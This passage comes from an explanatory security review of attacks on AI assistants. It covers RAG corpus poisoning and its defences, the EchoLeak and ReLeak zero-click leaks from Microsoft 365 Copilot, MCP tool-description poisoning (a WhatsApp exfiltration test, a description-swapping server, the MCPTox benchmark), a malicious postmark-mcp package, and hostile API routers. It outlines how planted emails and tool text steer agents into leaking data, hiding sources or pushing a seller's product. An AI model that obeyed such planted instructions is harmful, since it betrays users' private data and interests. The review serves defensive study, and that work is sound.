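Zou and colleagues measured retrieval, but on an easier version of the problem. The application retrieved five passages and they planted five, which crowded out nearly all the legitimate ones. A false statement about the subject of a question also resembles the question, so even when they added nothing to help retrieval, 48% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions were false. The payload that told the model to say "Yes" was unrelated to any question, which is probably why it was never retrieved without such help. When Chang and colleagues planted a single false passage on Natural Questions, the success rate was 58%,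 both with their own method and with the one from *PoisonedRAG*.

De Stefano and colleagues also tested the whole process from search to answer in 2024, using a small collection of about 3,100 documents. One false document per question, with nothing added to help retrieval, produced the attacker's answer 19% of the time and a mixture of true and false answers another 19%. Most attacks designed to raise a document's rank settled at a success rate of around 40%, and the researchers concluded that a higher rank did not reliably produce a hijacked answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already limited the attacker to one planted text per question.

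The criticism is therefore fair for work on injected instructions, especially tests on agents, but not for work on false facts, where researchers had been measuring retrieval for two years.

### False facts and false orders

Poisoned documents that state falsehoods need different defences from those that contain commands. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the planted passage states that Tim Cook has been the chief executive of OpenAI since 2024. A filter that looks for commands will pass this passage because it contains none. Training a model to ignore stray instructions doesn't help either, for the same reason that it wouldn't help against a connector that changes a due date.

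False facts can lead an assistant to take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. De Stefano et al. describe an attacker who emails a user, pretending to be a colleague with a new address. Whenever the user then asks for the colleague's address, the assistant gives the attacker's. If the user has the assistant send a contract to that address, the attacker receives it, even though the attack used no injected instructions.

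False facts also seem to work better than planted instructions for changing answers. Zou and colleagues compared the two, again using five texts per question. Instructions to give a wrong answer succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 71% on MS MARCO, while false facts supporting the same answer succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the application retrieved fewer of the instructions.

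Instructions remain the more direct way to make an agent run a script or write to every contact. They can also get past a defence that looks only for false claims, because everything else in the document may be true. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agents that ran malware still gave correct answers, so fact-checking those answers would have found no errors.

### Controlling who writes, and labelling who wrote

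The most direct defence is to limit who can add or change documents, since an attacker who can't write to the collection can't poison it. The practical benefit is hard to quantify. The experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues both start with an attacker who already has write access, so neither measures the effect of removing that access.

The defence suits a company handbook that a few people maintain, although an insider could still poison it. It suits Wikipedia less well, because an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents, according to an estimate that Zou and colleagues cite. It hardly suits an inbox, because strangers can write to it, and the 2025 data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot began with an email.

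If strangers can add text to the collection that the system searches, the application can at least label each passage with its source, so that the model doesn't give an unknown sender's claim about a bill the same weight as the accountant's. The label has to come from the application's own records, because an attacker can put any author's name in a planted text.

There is little evidence on labels either. The closest test is of Astute RAG, a defence that labels whether information came from retrieved passages or the model's own knowledge, then looks for conflicts between the two. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ShieldRAG* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and five planted passages per question. Astute RAG cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 64% to 20%. The labels are only one part of the method, so their share of the improvement is unknown. They also don't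 identify who wrote a passage.

### Changing the search

Features that developers add for other reasons may provide some protection. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many existing attacks became much weaker when the application split documents into chunks and reranked the results. A planted document that scores well as a whole can break into chunks that score badly, and rerankers give higher scores to passages that plainly answer the question. Those attacks were not designed to get past these steps, so newer ones might still succeed.

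Hybrid search has stopped some poisoning attacks in tests but not others. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), it blocked every attack of one type, which used pairs of planted documents. But *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted documents still reached the results for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries when the attacker used only two random words from each query. That experiment measured only retrieval, not the effect on answers.

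De Stefano and colleagues varied ten settings, including chunk size, search method and reranking, and found that none gave much protection. The most protective combination badly damaged the application's normal performance. They also found that attacks worked less well when the collection held several unpoisoned documents with the same information.

Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones, but this gives only limited protection. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the attack by Zou and colleagues still succeeded 41% of the time when the model read 50 passages, of which only about five were planted. Removing exact duplicates did not affect the attack, because the five planted passages were all worded differently.

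### Comparing the passages

Much better evidence supports comparing retrieved passages with one another. Wei and colleagues' ShieldRAG first discards passages whose word overlap with the question is suspiciously high or low. It then writes a separate answer from each remaining passage and searches again for evidence about each answer, leaving out the passages it started from. Finally, it weighs the new evidence against the model's existing knowledge.

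With five planted passages per question, this method cut the attack success rate from 64% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 88% to 14% on HotpotQA. RobustRAG, an older method, also reads each passage separately but combines the results without a second search. It lowered the rates only to 58% and 84%, probably because the planted passages could outvote the legitimate ones.

Wei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In a separate run on HotpotQA, it raised the success rate against ShieldRAG modestly, from 20% to 27%, but the attacker had adapted only to the word-overlap filter and not to the later steps.

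The test questions also favour the defence. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions set correctly with no documents at all, so it often knew the correct answer and could compare it with the false one. When the researchers removed the step that uses the model's own knowledge, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 14%. A model has no such knowledge of which bills a user was emailed this morning, so ShieldRAG would probably protect an email assistant less well than it did in these tests.

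*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats close similarity between passages as a warning sign, because planted passages that support the same false answer tend to resemble one another more than legitimate passages do. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, groups them by similarity and removes the most suspicious group. On HotpotQA, with Llama 2 13B and five planted passages, it reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 6%. The rate was 23% against an attacker who could see the defence's feedback and chose less similar passages.

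Honest sources often agree too. When Jiao and colleagues filled an unpoisoned collection with honest passages that stated the same facts in different words, GuardRAG removed many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The removed passages provided the same kind of repetition that made attacks less effective in tests by De Stefano and colleagues. GuardRAG also never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so a single planted email like those in the Enron tests would usually remain.

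Testing each passage separately could in principle catch a single poisoned passage. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) leaves out one passage at a time and measures how much the model's answer and its uncertainty change. Combined with a search model trained to rank poisoned passages lower, this test reduced the measured attack success rate on Natural Questions to zero. With five passages, the model has to run six times per question instead of once, which is a lot of extra computation for a busy service. Because the method looks for passages that change the answer, it might also miss a payload that makes an agent run malware but leaves the answer unchanged.

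## The 2025 data leak found in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most experiments on poisoned collections used systems that the researchers had set up themselves. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit retrieval in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams that businesses already relied on. One email to an employee could make Copilot send private company data to an attacker, even if the employee didn't open the email or click on anything.

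Aim's research team named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Both companies disclosed it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The team's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), gives the fullest account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study published that September, analyses the flaw using public material. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm the flaw, but Microsoft confirmed it in an advisory of a few sentences.

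### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot is a RAG application that searches an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, and it can read only what the employee using it is allowed to read. The attack broke neither rule, because anyone can email an employee and Copilot searched the mailbox along with the other sources.

The researchers' email first had to pass a classifier, a program that Microsoft had trained to spot planted instructions before they reached the model. The email got through by looking like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia points out that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train. Work email is also full of legitimate requests, so a stricter classifier would probably block some of those too.

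The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something the email appeared to cover. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. Copilot apparently had no control at this stage to keep a stranger's email separate from internal documents. Someone asking about a project's budget could therefore get an answer based on the finance team's spreadsheet, last week's chat and the attacker's email, all in one context window.

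Once there, the email directed the model to pick out sensitive details from the rest of the context and include them in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot's permission system might have stopped this, but it checks whether the employee may read a file, and the employee could. It cannot check whose instructions the model is following when it uses the file, which is the "confusable deputy" problem that David C warned about.

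To get the data out, the attack had Copilot include a web address containing the stolen text in its answer. Whoever runs a web server can see the full address in every request, so loading the address delivers the text. Microsoft had two controls against this. A filter was supposed to remove external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of sites from which the page could load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser sent the address to that service, which then requested it from the attacker's server.

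Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the user, but the email got Copilot to omit the email from those sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### Why no click was needed

In the researchers' first working version, Copilot showed a link, and the data leaked only if the user clicked it. They then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically. One intermediate version still required the user to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but the final version did not.

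"Zero-click" here means that the user does nothing beyond using Copilot normally. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which suggests that the attack could begin by itself. In the researchers' video, however, as described in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email. Someone who never used Copilot would have been safe, but the distinction matters little for daily users, because the product is designed for asking questions about work.

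Aim Security and others called EchoLeak the first of its kind, which is true only in a narrow sense. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, although the only known attacks were the researchers' own tests. Willison (2025) counted it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Rehberger reported an early case, in Bing Chat, in 2023. Ravia more carefully claims that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit. It could take anything in the context, including the chat history.

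### A score of 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. The score combines how much damage an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. For a flaw whose effects spread beyond the faulty component, the formula is:

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place

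Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records the full rating, which describes a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no account and no action by the user. These are the worst possible values, and they give an exploitability of 3.89. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high, the risk of altered data low and the risk of an outage nil, which gives an impact of 4.72. The score is 1.08 times their sum of 8.61, or 9.3. If the attack had required a click, exploitability would have dropped to 2.84 and the score to 8.2.

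*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5. CVSS gives that score to an equally easy attack if the assessor counts only the loss of confidentiality and treats the damage as confined to the faulty component. The two scores may therefore differ over whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system or several, and not over how the attack worked. CVSS predates assistants that make this distinction unclear.

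Neither number measures how likely an attack was. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, listed the flaw as not exploited and rated future exploitation as less likely. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Ravia knew of no victims. A US government assessment also recorded no exploitation, but it was made on the day of the announcement and is unlikely to have involved much investigation.

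This is reasonably good evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and was well placed to look for suspicious requests, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its servers. Customers had much less evidence to examine. The attack left them with an odd-looking answer that did not name the email behind it.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side" and that Microsoft had needed time to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

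The advisory says only that Microsoft had "fully mitigated" the vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral, relying partly on reports, describe two changes. Copilot began removing embedded images and the kind of link used in the attack from incoming external content, and customers got options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Microsoft also promised further layers of defence but did not specify them.

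The link and image changes closed the path that the researchers had found, but the model still had no way to tell an employee's instructions from a stranger's. Gruss made this point in June 2025, calling the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" the basic design flaw. Aim sold protection against such attacks and so had an interest in describing the problem as unsolved, but later events have supported this view.

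### Three more leaks in 2026

On 3 December 2026 the same research team, by then called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on the same product. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as coming one year after EchoLeak. All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering a legitimate request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one sent data out through the address of an image, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose documented block on outgoing traffic failed. The image route again passed through a Microsoft service, this time Bing, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains. Microsoft patched the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers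 know of no real attacks. They concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

ReLeak is strong evidence that fixing one attack chain does not remove the class of flaw. More than a year after the EchoLeak repair, a stranger's email could still reach the model and direct what it did with private data. ReLeak is weaker evidence about how exposed companies were in practice, because finding such a chain takes skilled people a long time (the team spent about three months analyzing Copilot before finding EchoLeak) and a demonstration does not show how often the attack would work on ordinary mailboxes.

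### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a channel through which data can leave. An assistant that lacks any one of these cannot leak data this way, even if its model follows injected instructions. Copilot had all three, each for a good reason.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave seems the easiest defense, since few people need their assistant to load images from unknown sites. Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict list of permitted sites and a check on every address in an answer. EchoLeak got past such a list because one permitted service forwarded requests, and any service that does this makes the list unsafe. Browser restrictions also don't help when the assistant can visit websites itself. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's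 Deep Research feature, used an email to make the agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring would necessarily have recorded it.

A company could instead keep outside text away from the assistant. In comments to SC Media, Ensar Seker of the security firm SOCRadar suggested that organisations stop tools like Copilot from taking in external email. This would make the assistant less useful to people whose work consists of answering clients. It also would not have stopped the attack on Copilot's enterprise search described in *SearchLeak* (2026), which the security company Varonis disclosed in June. In that attack, the instruction arrived in a link, and one click was enough to steal emails, private files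 and login codes.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a score of only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the required click. Under the CVSS formula, requiring a click would have lowered EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to no lower than 8.2, so Microsoft must also have judged the impact differently. Comparing the leaks' scores is therefore a poor way to tell whether Copilot is getting safer.

The remaining option is to limit which private data can share a context with untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by level of trust and drawing each answer from a single level. Copilot would use internal sources by default and include outside messages only when the user asks for them. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. However, their table of defences lists this measure as failing against the zero-click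 leak. They ran no experiments, so the paper does not resolve the contradiction.

The argument in their text is the more convincing one for internal files, because an email that never enters the context can't control what the model does there. It is less convincing for the mailbox. A law firm's client emails all come from outside, and many are as sensitive as anything on its own servers. If Copilot assigns all outside email the same trust level, an attacker's email can still share a context with a client's.

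## Tool servers that carry or give hostile instructions

Microsoft chose the sources that Copilot searches, but users of many other assistants connect tools themselves, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 as a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, and any application that supports the standard can use the server's tools, for example to send a message or check the weather. Developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month when the project released the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

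Installing a server means trusting its developer in two ways. The server's code acts on the user's behalf, and its text goes into the context window, where it can change how the model uses every other tool.

### How a server's text reaches the model

The client is the part of the application that talks to servers. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange runs as follows:

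1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. A weather tool might take the name of a city.
2. The application puts this material in the context window so that the model knows what it can use. It usually does this before the user has asked anything.
3. When the model writes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs its own code.
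4. The server returns a result, and the client adds it to the conversation.
5. If the list of tools changes later, the server can notify the client, which then fetches the list again.

The server's owner writes the tool descriptions and controls the results, so either can contain an instruction to the model. The owner can also start with harmless text and replace it with hostile instructions once people rely on the server. A server with an honest owner can still pass on someone else's instruction, as when a messaging tool returns a stranger's message.

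A hostile tool result works much like the hostile emails in earlier cases, but a hostile tool description is present from the start of the session. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that a server can therefore manipulate a model that never calls it. Because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, one server's description can also contain instructions about another server's tools.

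### The fact of the day

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) and tested it on Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. In one test, the description of a tool for adding two numbers made the agent read a password file and a private login key, then send both to the server as an extra input. In another, the adding tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker through a trusted server's email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient.

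Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined this with a description that changed after installation. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. At installation, their server's description mentioned only the facts. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions about the WhatsApp tool.

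When the user next sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the chat history from its context. It never called the fact tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the agent had addressed the message to the attacker.

The user had two chances to object, but neither was likely to reveal the attack. Some clients displayed a tool's description at installation, when it was still harmless, but did not alert the user when it changed. Cursor and Claude Desktop also asked for confirmation before each call, but the call was to the trusted WhatsApp tool. The dialog showed a phone number without a name, which few people would recognise, and the start of an ordinary greeting. The stolen text was further along the same line, and the user had to scroll sideways to see it.

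A user who approves a tool once is therefore approving text that its author can later replace. Approving each call is safer in principle, but the approval dialog does not show which server's text led the model to make the call.

On 9 April, the researchers added a test without a hostile server. The trusted tool returned a stranger's WhatsApp message as a result, and that message made the agent leak the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than one using a tool description. The researchers suggested that models may have learned to give tool results less authority, which would fit the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

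Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, published screenshots of successful runs but no success rate. The demonstrations are good evidence that the method worked on the clients of the time, but weak evidence of how reliably it worked.

### The same trick outside the laboratory

In August 2026, Pillar Security found someone trying to spread a server that changed its tool descriptions in a similar way. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server's two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally until the client had made three tool calls. The server then returned descriptions directing the agent to look for login keys, cloud passwords and command histories, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the server once or twice would have seen nothing suspicious.

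The hostile server's promoter submitted 23 changes to other people's software projects on GitHub within 74 minutes. Most of them would have added the server to a project's settings, so that developers working on the project might connect to it without choosing to. When Fogel reviewed the submissions, project owners had closed 19, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as accepted. This way of spreading the server seems to have failed.

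The server's behaviour arguably broke a rule in the specification published two weeks earlier. Under that rule, a server's set of tools may change over time, but not as a side effect of a client's other requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) presents the rule as part of removing sessions from the protocol, which was meant to make large services easier to run. An attacker has no reason to obey the rule, but a client could treat a breach as a warning sign.

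### How often models follow a poisoned description

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements in *MCPTox*, a benchmark of 1,348 test cases built with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to the list in the model's system prompt, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned tool's description.

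Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest, at 5.1%. The most effective type of attack, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, let the model use the tool the user wanted but changed one of its inputs, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks meant to make the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the poisoned tool was disguised as the one the user needed, and 26.7% when it was disguised as a background process.

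Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack because it is less stealthy. Users might not consider this a successful defence, since the assistant still sent a request to a hostile server.

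Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. They support this partly with Qwen3, which can answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning:

| Qwen3 version | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
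| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every version much more vulnerable. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter version did better than the smaller one, and the largest did better than the 32-billion one.

The researchers also tested tool descriptions containing payloads from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that puts payloads in tool results. On the smallest Qwen3 model, these payloads succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Invariant Labs had found that its payload for a tool description did not work unchanged in a message. A model's score against one kind of attack seems to be a poor predictor of its score against the other.

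The two groups offer incompatible explanations for this, and neither tested its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a tool description is one of many descriptions. Invariant Labs suggests that results are less prominent than descriptions.

MCPTox tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates do not describe today's assistants. Training a model to distrust tool results may not help much here, because the poisoned text was in the system prompt.

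### When the model writes a program instead

In applications that use MCP, the model usually calls tools one at a time, but in some newer ones it writes a program that calls them all. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on tasks involving ten servers, using several GPT models. The design in which the model writes a program used significantly fewer tokens and finished sooner.

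In this design, the application loads only the tool definitions it needs, after the user asks a question. The model writes a program that runs in a sandbox, and only the final result returns to the context window. For example, the model can get the averages from a huge spreadsheet without reading it. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and writes a new version.

This might have prevented the WhatsApp theft, because an application that loaded only the messaging tools would not have shown the model the fact tool's description. But Felendler and colleagues found that the design created new openings elsewhere, and they identified 16 classes of attack across five phases of the process. For example, a hostile server can put text in an error message, and the model may act on that text when it rewrites the program. The consequences may also be worse, because a program can do far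 more than a single tool call with fixed inputs.

They recommend running the program in a container, which limits its access to the rest of the computer, and checking the code before it runs and the results afterwards. With this design, developers have to contain what the model writes as well as worry about what it reads, which is their main concern in the usual design.

### Servers that want a sale

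A tool server's owner may want to influence recommendations rather than steal anything. The owner of a hotel-booking server, for example, might want assistants to recommend a particular hotel. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, from October 2026, studied this kind of influence on proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request. Text planted by sellers raised simulated users' approval of a product in every combination tested. The sellers did not use MCP specifically, but someone who runs a tool server can write at least as much of what the agent reads as those sellers could.

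The sellers' text steered three decisions such an agent makes anyway: which product to recommend, how to relate it to the user, and what further help to offer, such as preparing a setup checklist. The agent itself found the personal reasons in information it already had permission to read.

Wang and colleagues (not the MCPTox team) also replayed the recommendations with parts changed. Accurately connecting the product to the user's needs mattered more than adding detail. In longer conversations, the seller's goal could keep shaping how the agent answered objections, even when the user did not agree in the end.

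The tests covered 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty under each condition. The product always met the user's basic requirements but was sometimes worse than its rivals on quality and cost. The results therefore apply to choices between plausible options and do not show that an agent could sell people something useless.

A confirmation dialog offers little protection against this, because the user is happy to confirm. Checking the facts may not help either, since everything the agent says about the product can be true. The main harm is that the agent is no longer advising the user in the user's interest.

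### A server that did not need to deceive the model

In September 2025, a server called postmark-mcp stole email without injecting any instructions. It was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and appeared to connect assistants to the email service Postmark, which was not involved. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, someone had copied Postmark's legitimate code and published it under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker.

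The model wrote the right email to the right person, and the server correctly reported that it had sent it. Nothing in the model's context mentioned the extra copy, so immunity to prompt injection would not have reduced the leak. Such immunity would also not protect against an API router that altered the model's responses.

In this respect, postmark-mcp was ordinary malware. The agent's role was to use the tool repeatedly without anyone watching. A person sending the same emails through the package would probably not have noticed the copies either.

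It is unclear how much the attacker stole. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 downloads in total. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, dated the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September (*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, 2025). If those dates are right, the package had no malicious code for only two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description of a tool that teams had come to rely on.

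The attacker deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it. The public vulnerability database OSV listed the package as malicious on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

### Old web flaws behind new tools

Sometimes the model delivers the attack to a server that is badly written but not malicious. A tool that builds a database query or a system command from its inputs may accept them unchecked because they come from the model, but an attacker can influence what the model sends. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examine eight familiar web flaws that attackers can reach this way. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing flaw rather than creating a new one.

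Five of the eight have documented examples. In one, a chatbot could run any query on its database, so an outsider could get the contents of the user table by asking for them in plain English. In a related attack, a planted database record made the chatbot tell other users that there were no job postings. In another example, an MCP server ran system commands containing text from the model. The other three are scenarios the researchers constructed by analogy.

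The researchers tested one of these three, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. This can expose internal services that outsiders cannot reach directly. They built a small web application with a tool-using model and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. They conclude that the weakness lies in the application, but that the chance of exploiting it depends heavily on the model.

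This case is more hopeful than most because the established remedies still work on the model's output. Parameterised queries protect a database from values that a model supplies just as they do from values that a user types. If the model writes the whole query, the developer can still restrict which tables the chatbot's account may read. Switching to a model that is less susceptible to attacks would make the flaw harder to exploit but would not remove it.

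### Pins, signatures and separate servers

Invariant Labs recommended in April 2025 that clients "pin" tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. The client then compares this hash with that of any description the server sends later. Fogel made much the same recommendation 16 months later. Pinning would have revealed the change in both the WhatsApp test and the Deadbugz server.

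It would not detect a description that was hostile from the start, or a hostile result. It would also have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which was in the code. Users could have avoided that change by staying on an earlier version of the package. But when a server runs on its owner's computer, the owner can replace the code without the client detecting it.

A pin is useful only if the client acts on a mismatch. Fogel recommends that the client show the user what changed and require renewed approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions. But honest developers also update their descriptions, and a user who sees such a warning every week may stop reading it. Developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction, according to a March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers.

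A digital signature on a tool description can show who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Felendler and colleagues cite a related proposal to use methods from software package libraries to verify publishers and check the integrity of tools. A check on the publisher could have exposed postmark-mcp as an impostor, but it would not stop a verified publisher who turns dishonest, because that publisher can sign the hostile version too.

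Isolating servers from each other is probably the most promising of these defences against interference between tools, but the isolation has to cover the text the model reads. Invariant Labs notes that running the fact-of-the-day server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the server's code did nothing harmful. The application would need to keep that server's description out of the context while the model used WhatsApp, or stop data from passing between different servers' tools without permission. Either measure makes an assistant less convenient, because people often connect several servers so that the assistant can combine them.

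The Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. They describe how a client could mark a session as tainted once the model has read untrusted content and apply stricter approval rules from then on. They also observe that most clients still treat installation as enough reason to trust a server.

The current specification's rules for tools do not require pinning, signing or renewed approval, and the July 2026 revision did not add these requirements. The rules recommend, but do not require, that a server announce changes to its tool list. The announcement goes to the client, not the user, and a hostile server can choose not to send it. The new version also lets clients keep a copy of the list for a time the server suggests, but this is meant to save repeated requests, and the client may accept altered text when it fetches the list again.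 On separating servers, the rules for tools recommend only that clients distinguish between tools with the same name.

The rules also recommend that a person be able to refuse tool calls and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them. Most of the firm security requirements apply to servers, which must check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools and sanitise their outputs. These requirements would help an honest server resist the old web flaws, but a hostile server can ignore them.

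The Model Context Protocol specification places one firm trust requirement on clients, which is to treat a tool's annotations (optional labels such as "read-only") as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server could label a tool read-only and have it delete files. The specification has no equivalent requirement for the tool's description, which the attacks in MCPTox and the WhatsApp test used.

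## API routers between an agent and its model

An API router handles everything that passes between an agent and its model, whereas a tool server handles only calls to its own tools. People use routers to reach models from several companies with one key, to switch models when a provider is overloaded, and to save money. Routers are especially common where providers restrict direct access or make it expensive, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an analysis of the largest study of the subject. The term covers cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, programs that companies run themselves, such as LiteLLM, and resellers on online marketplaces.

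Adding a router usually means changing one address in the agent's settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. Of the 25 for which a custom address made sense, 23 let users supply their own key or address.

### Two connections instead of one

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, normally keeps a conversation private between the agent and the model's provider. A router splits this into two connections:

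1. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router, because the router's address is the one in its settings.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the user's account and selects a provider.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request, usually with its own provider key.
4. The response comes back over the second connection. The router decrypts it, records the usage, and encrypts it again for the agent.

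The whole conversation is in plain text on the router's computer as it passes between the two connections. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that routers are meant to work this way. An eavesdropper elsewhere on the network would have to break the encryption, but a router doesn't, because it is an endpoint the user chose. Checking the router's certificate doesn't help, because the certificate proves only that the agent has reached the right router.

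Routers can also forward requests to other routers. A developer might buy access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. Every router in the chain can read and change the conversation, and the developer knows about only the first.

### Changing requests, changing responses and copying secrets

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add charts to a program, and the agent needs to install a charting library. Before the request reaches the model, a hostile router could add a sentence that recommends the attacker's library. This is prompt injection, and the router can give the sentence any message role, including the user's.

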